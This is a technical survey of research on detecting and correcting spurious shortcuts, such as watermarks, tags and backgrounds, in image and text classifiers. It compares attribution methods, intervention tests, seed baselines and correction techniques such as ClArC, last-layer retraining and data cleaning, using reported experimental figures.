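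Edits to pictures have the same problem. Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hide and Seek* that a solid black patch removes a feature completely, but a network may respond to the unnatural patch itself. Blurring looks more natural but usually preserves the region's average colour, so it would barely affect a network that relied on a colour cast. An engineer can try several kinds of fill and also cover an area of the same size in pictures without the artefact. If the output falls as much in those pictures, the patch is the cause. Inserting an artefact needs a similar check, because unfamiliar pictures can cause errors by themselves, as with the coloured digits.

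### Artefacts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used an insertion test to create models with known biases, then checked whether explanations revealed those biases. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or recognised ten breeds of dog. The researchers added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

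For each trained model, they inserted the artefact into clean pictures that the model had not assigned to that class, then measured the share that it now did assign to it. They called a model "spurious" if this share was above 85%, and "normal" if it was below 10% for every class and all three artefacts.

They tested four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation (which passes back only positive signals). They compared heatmaps using structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. They call 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The ranges below cover the four methods on the bone-age task.

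| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on pictures with the artefact, against an ideal heatmap marking only the artefact | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Spurious against normal model, on clean pictures | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Spurious against normal model, on pictures with the artefact | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The heatmaps marked the tag fairly well in pictures that contained one, but they failed to mark the blur even in pictures that had it. The comparison on clean pictures represents the situation of an engineer who doesn't know about the artefact and so has no reason to include it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not reveal the bias to that engineer.

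Their figures support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. In the tag experiment, only guided backpropagation gave similar heatmaps for the two models on clean pictures (0.75). The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own scale, so the heatmaps did differ. The researchers don't report the similarity between two normal models trained with different seeds, so a score of 0.37 could reflect either the tag or ordinary variation between training runs. Even if the tag caused the difference, a heatmap of a clean picture can't highlight the tag, because the tag isn't in the picture.

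Concept activation vectors had a similar limitation. They revealed reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but they did not reveal reliance on the blur. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. An automatic method that cuts pictures into segments and treats each as a possible concept isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

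The researchers also considered influence functions, which rank training pictures by their effect on the loss for one test picture. When the test picture was tagged, a spurious model's top-ranked training pictures included more tagged ones, but someone first had to choose a tagged test picture.

### What people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious features and left the other uninformed. Participants saw explanations of one kind, or only the model's predictions, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. These are the median ratings:

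| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants who saw concept scores rejected the spurious model. Uninformed participants gave it a median rating of 4 when they saw predictions alone and 3 when they saw any of the explanations. SmoothGrad and concept scores seem to have warned them about the spurious model specifically, since the normal model's rating stayed at 4. Influence functions lowered the normal model's rating just as much as the spurious model's. But a rating of 3 is neutral, and an engineer with a deadline might well deploy a model that received it.

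A reply to this work, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), suggests that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple pictures of shapes, each from different starting weights. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then used the explanations of the other 60 to classify those models as spurious or normal.

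Using heatmaps of clean pictures from the class that the artefact had accompanied in training, the classifier was right 84% of the time when the artefact was a small square, 90% when it was a stripe and 86% when it was noise. Guessing would give 50%. On clean pictures of other classes, its accuracy was only 59% to 69%. The heatmaps came from many models with different starting weights, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain these results.

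Cardozo and colleagues also question the use of SSIM. In a test with artificial explanations, pure-noise heatmaps scored 0.965 against the ideal heatmap, compared with 1.000 for perfect ones. Adebayo and colleagues had found that unrelated images score close to zero, so SSIM evidently depends a good deal on the kind of picture.

The classifier doesn't solve the engineer's problem, because it learned from models known to be biased towards the artefact it later had to detect. An engineer who doesn't suspect the artefact has no such models to train it on.

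An explanation method can also miss a change because it was fitted to an earlier version of the network. Some methods train a second network to produce heatmaps quickly. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trained one to explain a vision transformer, then fine-tuned the transformer for one epoch with a small white circle in every picture of sunglasses. The transformer's accuracy on sunglasses pictures with the circle rose to 100%. The heatmap network at first still highlighted general features of the class, and it shifted towards the circle only over several update steps that used the fine-tuned transformer's output. An engineer who reused a heatmap network from an earlier checkpoint without updating it could easily overlook a new shortcut.

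### Declining reliance on known concepts

Tokas and colleagues tried a different way to notice an unknown shortcut. If a network comes to rely on something nobody has listed, it should rely less on the features people have listed. Their method, Hide and Seek, measures each listed concept with a removal test:

1. Use SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to find the 50 pictures that best fit a description such as "a person smiling".
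2. Find the patches that match the description most closely, usually about 7% of the picture, and hide them with whichever of seven fills best removes the concept according to SigLIP.
3. Subtract the network's probability for the class on the edited picture from its probability on the original.
4. Average the differences and divide by their standard deviation, which lowers the score of concepts with erratic results.

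To test it, they added a coloured block to between 0% and 100% of the training pictures, in steps of 10%. The block was always in the same position and had a different colour for each class. They trained one classifier at each rate, on photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and on everyday scenes (COCO-Stuff). They measured reliance on the block by the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on clean pictures minus accuracy on pictures where the block appears at the same rate as in training. The gap starts near zero and becomes more negative as the classifier relies more on the block.

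They then averaged the absolute scores of a fixed list of real concepts, 26 for the faces and 103 for the scenes. If a method works, this average should fall as the gap becomes more negative, so the two should be positively correlated across the 11 classifiers.

| Method | CelebA | COCO-Stuff |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Concept activation vectors (TCAV) | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Concept bottleneck, ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
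| Concept bottleneck, CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| Concept bottleneck, SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

The concept bottleneck methods train a second, simpler model to imitate the classifier using only named concepts, and use its weights as the scores. Hide and Seek was the only method with a strong correlation of the right sign on both collections. With 11 classifiers the estimate is rough, and a standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.51 to 0.96.

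These results look more encouraging than those of Adebayo and colleagues, who tested whether a person could tell that a particular model was biased. Tokas and colleagues instead measured a trend across models ranging from no bias to complete dependence on the block, with no human judge. A fall in their average doesn't show what replaced the listed concepts, and it might also occur because a classifier has simply become worse. Accuracy on clean pictures dropped as the models depended more on the block, so an engineer with clean validation data would have had a warning anyway. The experiment does not include two checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy.

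The two experiments share only one method, concept activation vectors, and in both, the scores for legitimate concepts gave no reliable sign of an unlisted artefact. Hide and Seek may do better because it is an intervention test, applied to the legitimate features instead of the artefact.

### False alarms

Heatmaps can mark an artefact that has no influence on the answer. Adebayo and colleagues added the tag to pictures given to their normal models, which ignored it, and scored how closely the heatmaps matched an ideal one that marks only the tag. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient scored 0.76 for the normal models and 0.71 for the spurious ones, so the heatmaps suggested slightly more reliance on the tag in the models that ignored it. Integrated gradients scored 0.77 for the normal models and 0.79 for the spurious ones. Concept activation vectors did not produce this kind of false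 alarm.

*Feature salience* (2026) argues more generally that attributions follow how prominent a feature is, rather than how informative it is for the task. It criticises the usual inference from the horse photographs, that a watermark must be a learned shortcut if it is highlighted and correlates with one label. This criticism applies only to the heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues also erased the watermark and pasted it elsewhere, and the classifier's answers changed.

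Attributions can also differ between models that give the same answers. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how often this happens in 24 tabular datasets, such as medical and credit records. The study compared logistic regression, a linear model, with four models built from decision trees. It used SHAP, which scores a feature by how much adding it to the input changes the output, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

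The comparison covered only the test cases on which all five models agreed, about 68% of the total. For each case, it compared how each pair of models ranked the features. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the linear model. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the two models did not have the same three most important features.

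Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions between features. If income depends on education multiplied by experience, a tree model can represent the product, while a linear model has to spread the effect over separate terms. Two checkpoints of one network have the same design, so this source of disagreement doesn't affect them. The figures for pairs of the same type are more relevant:

| Pair | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
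|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |

Thackshanaramana attributes the low agreement between networks to their random starting weights and the order of the training data. The networks were small and used tabular data, so the percentage may not apply to image models.

Another result in the study seems to contradict this, but it probably comes from comparing identical models. Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost, one of the tree models, with different seeds on the same data. The correlation was exactly 1.000, and the study concludes that variation in training "explains nothing". But the study used default settings, and *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) explains that models of this kind are deterministic unless they train on random subsets of the rows and columns. If the models were identical, the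 correlation doesn't measure how much explanations vary when training is random, as it nearly always is for a neural network.

Models that agree on every case may still rely on different features, and their attributions should then differ, so some of these disagreements may not be SHAP errors. Thackshanaramana ran no intervention tests, so we can't tell from the study which disagreements reflect real differences in reliance and which come from faulty attributions. Either way, an engineer who sees a changed explanation doesn't yet know whether it is related to an artefact.

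### A baseline from retraining

The seed baseline measures how much explanations differ between several copies of a network trained on the same data, with only the random seed varied. An engineer computes the explanations for every copy with the same method, settings and probe set. A difference between two checkpoints deserves attention if it is clearly larger than the differences between these copies.

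Suppose five ordinary fine-tuning runs end with 4%, 5%, 6%, 6% and 9% of the attribution on the watermark. The average is 6% and the standard deviation is 1.87 points. With only five runs, a new result differs significantly at the 5% level if it is more than about 5.7 points from the average. A version of the network with 10% on the watermark would therefore be within the normal range, even though its share is two thirds above the average, and a version with 12% would be just outside it.

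Published results suggest that explanations often vary widely between training runs. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) reports on networks that predict how students will do in online courses. The same features got very different importance scores across five copies with different seeds, while rerunning the explanation method on one copy changed the scores much less. In *The Explainability Illusion* (2026), across three training runs of a vision transformer on the same kind of data, the explanations could match the relevant parts of the picture in one run, be inverted in another, and have no clear relation to those parts in the third.

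The explanation method can add noise. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explains that common versions of SHAP estimate their scores from random samples, so two runs on the same model and input can give different results. Repeating the explanation for one fixed checkpoint measures this noise, and using more samples or averaging over many inputs reduces it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* combines its rankings of image regions over a whole dataset and compares models with permutation tests, which estimate how often randomly shuffled data would give as large a difference.

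The differences between fully trained copies are too loose a standard for comparing two checkpoints from the same run. Separate runs diverge from the start, while successive checkpoints share most of their history and should differ less. A fairer baseline is to start several runs from the earlier checkpoint, train each for the number of steps between the two checkpoints with the data in a different order, and measure how much the explanations change in each run.

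If the artefact is in the training data, though, all of these runs may learn the same bias, and the change would look normal. The placebo that Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend covers this case, as long as the placebo data do not contain the artefact.

Variation between seeds is not always harmless, either. If the explanations vary widely, the copies may rely on different features, as the BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned apparently did. The baseline can show that a change is unusual for this training procedure, but an engineer deciding about one particular checkpoint still needs to test that checkpoint directly.

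### From suspicion to test in text classifiers

UNMASK is an automated method that proposes possible shortcuts and then tests whether the model uses them. Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to the language models BERT and RoBERTa after fine-tuning both to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence contains a negative word".
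2. The pipeline corrects faulty code, merges duplicates and keeps patterns that go with one label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong, which are the minority group, and checks whether the model chooses that label unusually often.
4. GPT-4o rewrites sentences to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label.
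5. The pipeline averages Δp, the model's probability for the pattern's usual label after the edit minus its probability before.

A pattern counts as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which ten reached the final tests. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six.

| Pattern | Usual label | Average Δp (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
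|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neither | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negative word in the second sentence | Contradicts | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

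The last pattern had the strongest link with its label of all ten, with an odds ratio of 10. A strong correlation in the data need not affect the model, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this pattern's rejection as a sign of that, but the example is weak evidence. The average fall of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 points for negative words, which passed, but the test for negative words had 421 pairs of sentences and this one had 27. They estimate the smaller test's power at 0.34, so it would miss a real effect of the size they observed about two times in three.

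They also ran the pipeline on film reviews, where it should find nothing because words such as "terrible" are relevant to the task. Thirteen patterns of sentiment words had enough examples to test, and none passed. The average effect was under one point. The model may still rely on such words. The edits had to preserve the review's sentiment, so "terrible" would probably be replaced by another negative expression, which the model could use instead.

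The test depends on the quality of the rewritten sentences. A person checked 100 of the accepted edits, from this task and from a collection of online comments, and found that 94 had kept the correct label. An edit can also change other things, such as sentence length or tone. When several patterns occur together, the pipeline usually removes them all at once, so Δp is an upper limit for each one. Three of the nine patterns confirmed for BERT are versions of word overlap, and the model may well use a single shortcut for all three.

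Ravuru and Srivastava compared two finished models on the same set of edited sentences. An engineer could also run such a set on every checkpoint during fine-tuning. If Δp for negative words went from −1 to −8 points between two checkpoints, the model would have begun to rely on them in that interval. Producing the patterns and edits for the sentence-pair task cost less than $10. The pipeline can find only patterns that fit into a line of code, so it would miss a shortcut based on topic or writing style.

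## Checking that an artefact bias has been overcome

An engineer who finds that a network relies on a watermark can edit the network or train it further, and then has to check whether the correction worked. An explanation that no longer highlights the watermark isn't enough to show that it did, because it is compatible with four different outcomes. The table lists these outcomes and the results each should give in three tests.

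| Outcome | Can a probe decode the watermark? | Does erasing its old direction in the network change the output? | Does editing it in the picture change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network no longer represents it | No | No | No |
| The network represents it but doesn't use it | Yes | No | No |
| The network uses it through another route | Yes | Little or not at all | Yes |
| Only the explanation has changed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

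The last column measures reliance, so it shows whether the network has overcome the bias. The probe result is also useful, because a watermark that the network still represents could quickly regain its influence in further training. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a more complex probe, or one at another layer, may still detect the watermark.

### Projecting out a direction

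Anders and colleagues introduced a family of corrections called Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. The projective version inserts an extra step after a chosen layer. Let a be that layer's activations, v the watermark's direction scaled to length 1, and z the average activations of pictures from the same class without the watermark. The step replaces a with

a′ = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

where I is the identity matrix. Every picture then has as much of direction v as an average clean picture, and everything at right angles to v stays the same. The correction requires no retraining.

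The two-input network shows what can go wrong. Its output at the second checkpoint is 0.5a₁ + 1.5a₂. The watermark's direction before scaling is (1, 2), and z is (3, 0), the activations for a clean horse picture.

| Picture | Uncorrected score | After projection | With new output weights (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse and watermark | 5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Horse only | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Watermark only | 5 | 2.2 | −0.5 |
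| Neither | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |

After projection, the watermark adds nothing to the score of a horse picture and only 0.1 to that of an empty one, so the model would pass an intervention test. But the empty picture now scores higher than the horse picture. The projection has in effect changed the output weights to −0.2 and 0.1 and added a constant of 2.1, so a horse lowers the score. This happens because the horse and watermark directions overlap, which also distorted the erasure test.

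Real layers have many more units, but the overlap occurs there too. Delzer and Bender note that projection preserves performance on clean pictures only if the core and spurious features are roughly at right angles, which may not hold when data are scarce. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) reports strong correlations between artefact directions and the directions of other concepts. It therefore applies the projection only when a condition is met, such as the artefact being present or the model predicting a particular class. In the example, projecting only watermarked pictures would return the empty picture's score to 0. The watermark alone would still score 2.2, because z comes from horse pictures.

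Projection also leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so they still represent the watermark. Anders and colleagues call this suppression rather than unlearning. Delzer and Bender warn that if an engineer later fine-tunes those layers, the network may represent the artefact along a new direction, which the fixed projection would not remove, and the artefact would then affect the output again.

The augmentative version of ClArC does change the weights. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) describes both versions with one formula, a′ = a + γ(x)v. Projective ClArC sets γ(x) so that the amount of v matches the average clean picture. Augmentative ClArC sets it to match the average picture with the artefact, and training then continues with the artefact present in other classes too, so that the artefact stops predicting the label. Anders and colleagues also added the artefact directly to the pictures. When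 they fine-tuned the coloured-digit networks with 20% of the pictures of each digit in colour, all the networks became nearly as accurate on fully coloured pictures as on the realistic set.

Their results on ImageNet were less consistent. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy collapsed when the researchers added a jigsaw-puzzle pattern to every validation picture. With augmentative ClArC, it recovered to about 50%. The correction made little difference for a watermark found on pictures of garbage trucks, partly because pasting the watermark onto pictures had hardly affected either network.

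### Testing a correction with its own direction

Some artefacts, such as the mannequin heads in ImageNet's pictures of stoles, are hard to paste into a photograph, so Anders and colleagues added the artefact's direction v to the activations instead. Adding v in one layer lowered the average score for the correct class from 0.91 to 0.48 and raised the score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53. With the projection in place, the scores were 0.87 for the correct class and 0.11 for "stole".

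This test is partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge. A projection along v cancels an addition along v even if v represents something other than mannequin heads. They therefore also examined heatmaps, which revealed two failures. In pictures of ocarinas, which are small wind instruments, augmentative ClArC did not remove the relevance of the full coloured pattern it targeted.

The other failure involved pictures of stoles with rounded corners. Projection in an early layer removed relevance from the corners, but in a later layer it mainly removed relevance from the stole, and the corners' share went up. Every picture with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so it was impossible to separate the artefact from the garment using these examples.

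An easy control is to repeat the projection with random directions. When Anders and colleagues did this on the coloured digits, accuracy fell considerably, so the benefit of the real direction did not come from merely disturbing the network.

### Retraining the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on data with the same number of pictures from every group. It assumes that the network has already learned the core feature and simply gives the spurious one too much weight. The last column of the table above shows such a case. With output weights of 1 and −0.5, a horse scores 3 with or without the watermark, and an empty picture scores 0.

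The hidden units don't change, so the network still represents the watermark but no longer uses it as evidence for "horse". The network may still respond slightly to the watermark, as in the drop to −0.5 when it appears alone.

Delzer and Bender point out that the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. In the earlier example, 500 of the 10,000 pictures are in the minority. If half of these are horses without a watermark and half are other pictures with one, the balanced set can have 250 pictures from each of the four groups, or 1,000 in total. If one group has only 30 pictures, the balanced set can have at most 120, and those few pictures may not represent their groups well.

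### Penalising the explanation

A different approach adds a penalty for unwanted attributions to the loss, so that training minimises

prediction loss + λ × attribution outside the relevant region

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Someone has to mark the relevant region, for instance by outlining the horse. A related version of ClArC penalises the squared sensitivity to the watermark's direction, (∇f(a)·v)². Pahde and colleagues used it on medical images with sticking plasters, rulers and skin markings. Directions calculated from covariances left less sensitivity to these artefacts than directions from linear classifiers did.

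Training can change the explanation without changing what the network relies on. For example, the function from the discussion of integrated gradients, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), has zero slope at x = 2. A penalty on the gradient would therefore also be zero there, yet setting x to 0 would lower the output by 1. Similarly, a network could satisfy the penalty by making its response to the watermark flat around the training pictures, and still rely on it. Anders and colleagues raise a similar concern, citing earlier work that manipulated networks to produce arbitrary heatmaps without changing their predictions. They conclude that penalties in the loss cannot guarantee a real correction.

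### Why a successful correction can lower accuracy

Suppose a correction makes checkpoint B, which relies on the watermark, behave exactly like checkpoint A, which relies on the horse. Validation accuracy falls from 94.15% to 94.0%. If the watermark agreed with the label in every validation picture, accuracy would fall from 97% to 94%. The lost accuracy comes from pictures that B classified correctly with the help of the watermark.

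Anders and colleagues expect measured accuracy to fall when unlearning succeeds, and note that this makes success hard to distinguish from damage to the network. Measuring accuracy within each group can help, because general damage would lower it in both the majority and minority groups. In the example, the correction lowers accuracy by 3 points on the majority group but raises it by 54 points on the minority group.

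### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, compared corrections that change the training pictures with ones that constrain the explanation. They built a dataset by placing items from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures in ten classes, onto photographs from CIFAR-10. Each item had a random size, angle and position. They then added one of three shortcuts:

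- a coloured square in the upper left corner;
- a type of background that matched the item;
- a colour cast over the whole picture.

The shortcut matched the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. One test set kept the same rate, and another assigned shortcuts at random, so they matched 10% of the time. At the highest rate, a network that used only the shortcut would score about 95% on the matched test and 10% on the random one. The ordinary networks showed a weaker form of this pattern, doing better on the matched test and worse on the random one as the rate rose.

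The researchers tested four additions to the loss, each multiplied by a strength λ. In the table, y is the correct class, E is a mask that equals 1 on the item and 0 elsewhere, and ξ is the map of absolute gradients, scaled to sum to 1.

| Objective | Addition to the loss | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Cross-entropy of f(item only) and y | Correct answers when a plain colour replaces everything except the item |
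| Uncertainty | Divergence of f(item covered) from equal probabilities | No confident answer without the item |
| Invariance | Sum of ξ × (1 − E) | Little attribution outside the item |
| Alignment | 1 − cosine similarity of ξ and E | Attribution that matches the item's outline |

Sufficiency and uncertainty alter the inputs, while invariance and alignment act on the explanation. The researchers also combined all four. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, with five values of λ and five random seeds per value.

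Training on altered inputs raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. Constraining the attributions raised the share of attribution inside the item by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. An engineer who looked only at the heatmaps would therefore have preferred the attribution constraints, which did less to correct the network.

Sufficiency worked best for the coloured square and for backgrounds with a strong correlation, because keeping only the item removes both. It helped less with the colour cast, which also covers the item. Gains on the random test often came with losses on the matched test, as expected if the networks had come to rely less on the shortcut.

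The accuracy gains are somewhat optimistic. According to the main text, the researchers chose λ for each objective by its accuracy on the random-shortcut test, the same test on which they report the gains. (An appendix says they used the validation set.) An engineer with only biased data couldn't use that test to choose λ.

### Foreground preference

To measure reliance more directly, Dembinsky and colleagues tested the networks on pictures that contained only the item and on pictures that contained only the shortcut. They define foreground preference as

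Φ = A_FG − A_SC

where A_FG is accuracy on item-only pictures and A_SC is accuracy on shortcut-only pictures, in which the shortcut always matches the class. Suppose a network scores 60% on items alone and 90% on shortcuts alone, so its preference is −30 points. If a correction changes these figures to 70% and 40%, the preference becomes +30. But it would also rise to +30 if the scores fell to 50% and 20%, although the network would then be worse at recognising items. The two accuracies are therefore worth reporting alongside their difference.

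Ordinary networks relied mainly on the coloured square even when it matched the class only half the time. The sufficiency objective produced the most reliable shift towards the item, for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds. The uncertainty objective sometimes lowered accuracy on both shortcuts and items, which is hard to interpret as an improvement.

The item-only test probably favours the sufficiency objective to some extent, because that objective trains the network on the same kind of picture, an item against a plain background. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with such pictures. The random-shortcut test uses complete pictures, so its result is better evidence that the networks relied less on the shortcut.

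### When the explanation moves further than the network

The heatmap results suggest that some of the improvement was only in the explanation. Training had constrained the gradient, and the improvement carried over well to SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which also use gradients. It was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which cover or remove parts of the image and measure how the output changes.

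Dembinsky and colleagues also checked how well the explanations matched each network's behaviour. They altered pixels in order of relevance, starting once with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. If the explanation is faithful, the network's answer should change sooner when the most relevant pixels are altered first.

When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, the sufficiency objective improved accuracy on the random test and foreground preference, but this faithfulness score fell for all six explanation methods. The score also fell when the researchers used all four objectives against a coloured square that matched the class 95% of the time, even though accuracy on the random test had gone up, the network relied more on the item, and the heatmaps had moved towards it. The researchers interpret this to mean that the explanation had moved further than the network's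 behaviour.

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a bias is gone either. An uncorrected network can score well if its heatmap accurately marks the coloured square that the network relies on.

### Removing the pattern from the data

Another way to correct a network is to clean its training pictures. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, do this with a method called DictXAI. It describes each picture x as a sum of simple patterns d_j from a dictionary, using the strengths α_j that minimise

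½‖Σ α_j d_j − x‖² + λ Σ |α_j|

As in a sparse autoencoder, the penalty keeps most strengths at zero. DictXAI then divides the network's output among the patterns, much as a heatmap divides it among pixels. Subtracting α_j d_j removes pattern j from the image.

The researchers added a watermark to every 6 in a training set of handwritten digits, using a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying positions, or a small signature in separate experiments. They trained a network and a dictionary of 400 patterns on these pictures, identified the patterns whose relevance overlapped most with the watermark, and removed those patterns from the pictures. After retraining on the cleaned pictures, they tested the networks on a set of digits in which 20% carried the watermark, regardless of the digit.

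This test is sensitive to the bias. If a tenth of the digits are 6s, 18% of the pictures are other digits with the watermark and 8% are 6s without it, so a network that still used the watermark could misclassify about a quarter of them.

| Watermark | Patterns removed at best accuracy | Pixels removed at best accuracy, using LRP | Gap between DictXAI and training on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
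| Stripe | 2.8% | 7.5% | 0.7 points |
| Dotted line | 5.8% | 9.6% | 0.0 points |
| Signature | 1.0% | 5.7% | 0.2 points |

The retrained networks' heatmaps no longer visibly highlighted the watermark. When the researchers cleaned the pictures with other methods, the heatmaps still showed some reliance on it. Several of those methods also left distortions or grey patches in the pictures, and the retrained networks may have responded to these.

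The conditions were favourable because the researchers gave every method a mask showing exactly where the watermark was. The figures are also slightly optimistic, since they come from the best point on a curve of test accuracy.

The main text describes training networks from scratch, whereas the supplement describes fine-tuning the biased ones. A network trained from scratch would be unlikely to represent a watermark that was missing from its training data. A fine-tuned network might keep the representation without using it, and accuracy and heatmaps wouldn't show whether it had. Cleaning the data has a lasting advantage over editing a network, because engineers can also train later models on the cleaned data.

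### When another background takes over

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) gives an example of a cue that returns by another route. A concept bottleneck model first scores a picture for a list of concepts, then uses a simple layer to calculate the label from those scores, so an engineer can delete a concept such as "beach" directly.

Two concept-based models were tested on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. PIP-Net learns 100 to 200 concepts in the form of image patches. Post-hoc CBM uses CLIP to score 10 to 30 concepts described in words. Six people each chose which concepts to delete. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group.

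| Treatment | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Delete the chosen concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Delete, then retrain normally | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Delete, then retrain with CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Deleting concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but made Post-hoc CBM worse on average. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that Post-hoc CBM, the smaller model, depended so heavily on backgrounds that it had neglected the birds. After normal retraining on the same biased pictures, "water" and "bamboo" replaced deleted concepts such as "beach" and "forest" among its most important concepts, so a test for the deleted concepts alone would have missed its continued reliance on backgrounds.

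Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It records how strongly each picture activates those concepts, then trains a classifier to tell real pairs of activations and labels from pairs with shuffled labels. If η is the classifier's probability that a picture's pair is shuffled, the picture gets a weight of η/(1 − η).

Suppose half of the pictures contain a horse, and the watermark agrees with the label 95% of the time. Horses with the watermark make up 47.5% of the real pairs and 25% of the shuffled ones, so their weight is 25/47.5, or about 0.53. Horses without it make up 2.5% and 25%, so their weight is 10. Each minority picture then counts 19 times as much as a majority one, which cancels the correlation. CBDebug also mixes examples of the deleted concepts into low-weight pictures, without changing the pictures' labels.

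For Post-hoc CBM, the results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points for CBDebug and 15.8 for deletion alone. Reweighting without the added examples gave a higher average, 55.6%, so these results don't establish that the full method is better for this model.

In another experiment, a language model chose which concepts CBDebug would delete from a classifier of celebrity photographs. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. An engineer who judged the correction by average accuracy alone would have rejected it.

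On Waterbirds, after CBDebug, the five most important concepts for each type of bird all described the birds, such as "duck-like body" and "olive upper tail". Yet Post-hoc CBM's accuracy on the worst group was almost 22 points below its average of 73.6%. Some birds may be harder to recognise, but backgrounds could still influence the answer through concepts lower on the list. Swapping the background behind the same bird would help separate these explanations.

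## Choosing a model or a checkpoint

One training run may produce dozens of checkpoints, and a correction method with adjustable settings produces a different network for each setting. The usual rule is to keep the network with the highest validation accuracy. Delzer and Bender examined which networks this rule selects when a spurious feature matches the label as often in the validation pictures as in the training pictures.

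### What the usual rule selects

They used five image tasks, each with two classes and one spurious feature:

| Task | What defines the class | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Whether a celebrity is smiling | Opacity of a watermark in the corner |
| Blond | Whether a celebrity has blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer metastases in a tissue sample | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
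| Follicles | Layers of cells around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four tasks had two versions, each with 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of the pictures of both classes, so each class had 98 majority and two minority pictures for validation. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly on the spurious feature and the other was split 98% to 2%, so there was only one minority group, with two validation pictures. The follicle pictures kept their natural correlation, which was weaker. The test sets for the first four tasks were much larger, and most had equal numbers of pictures from every group.

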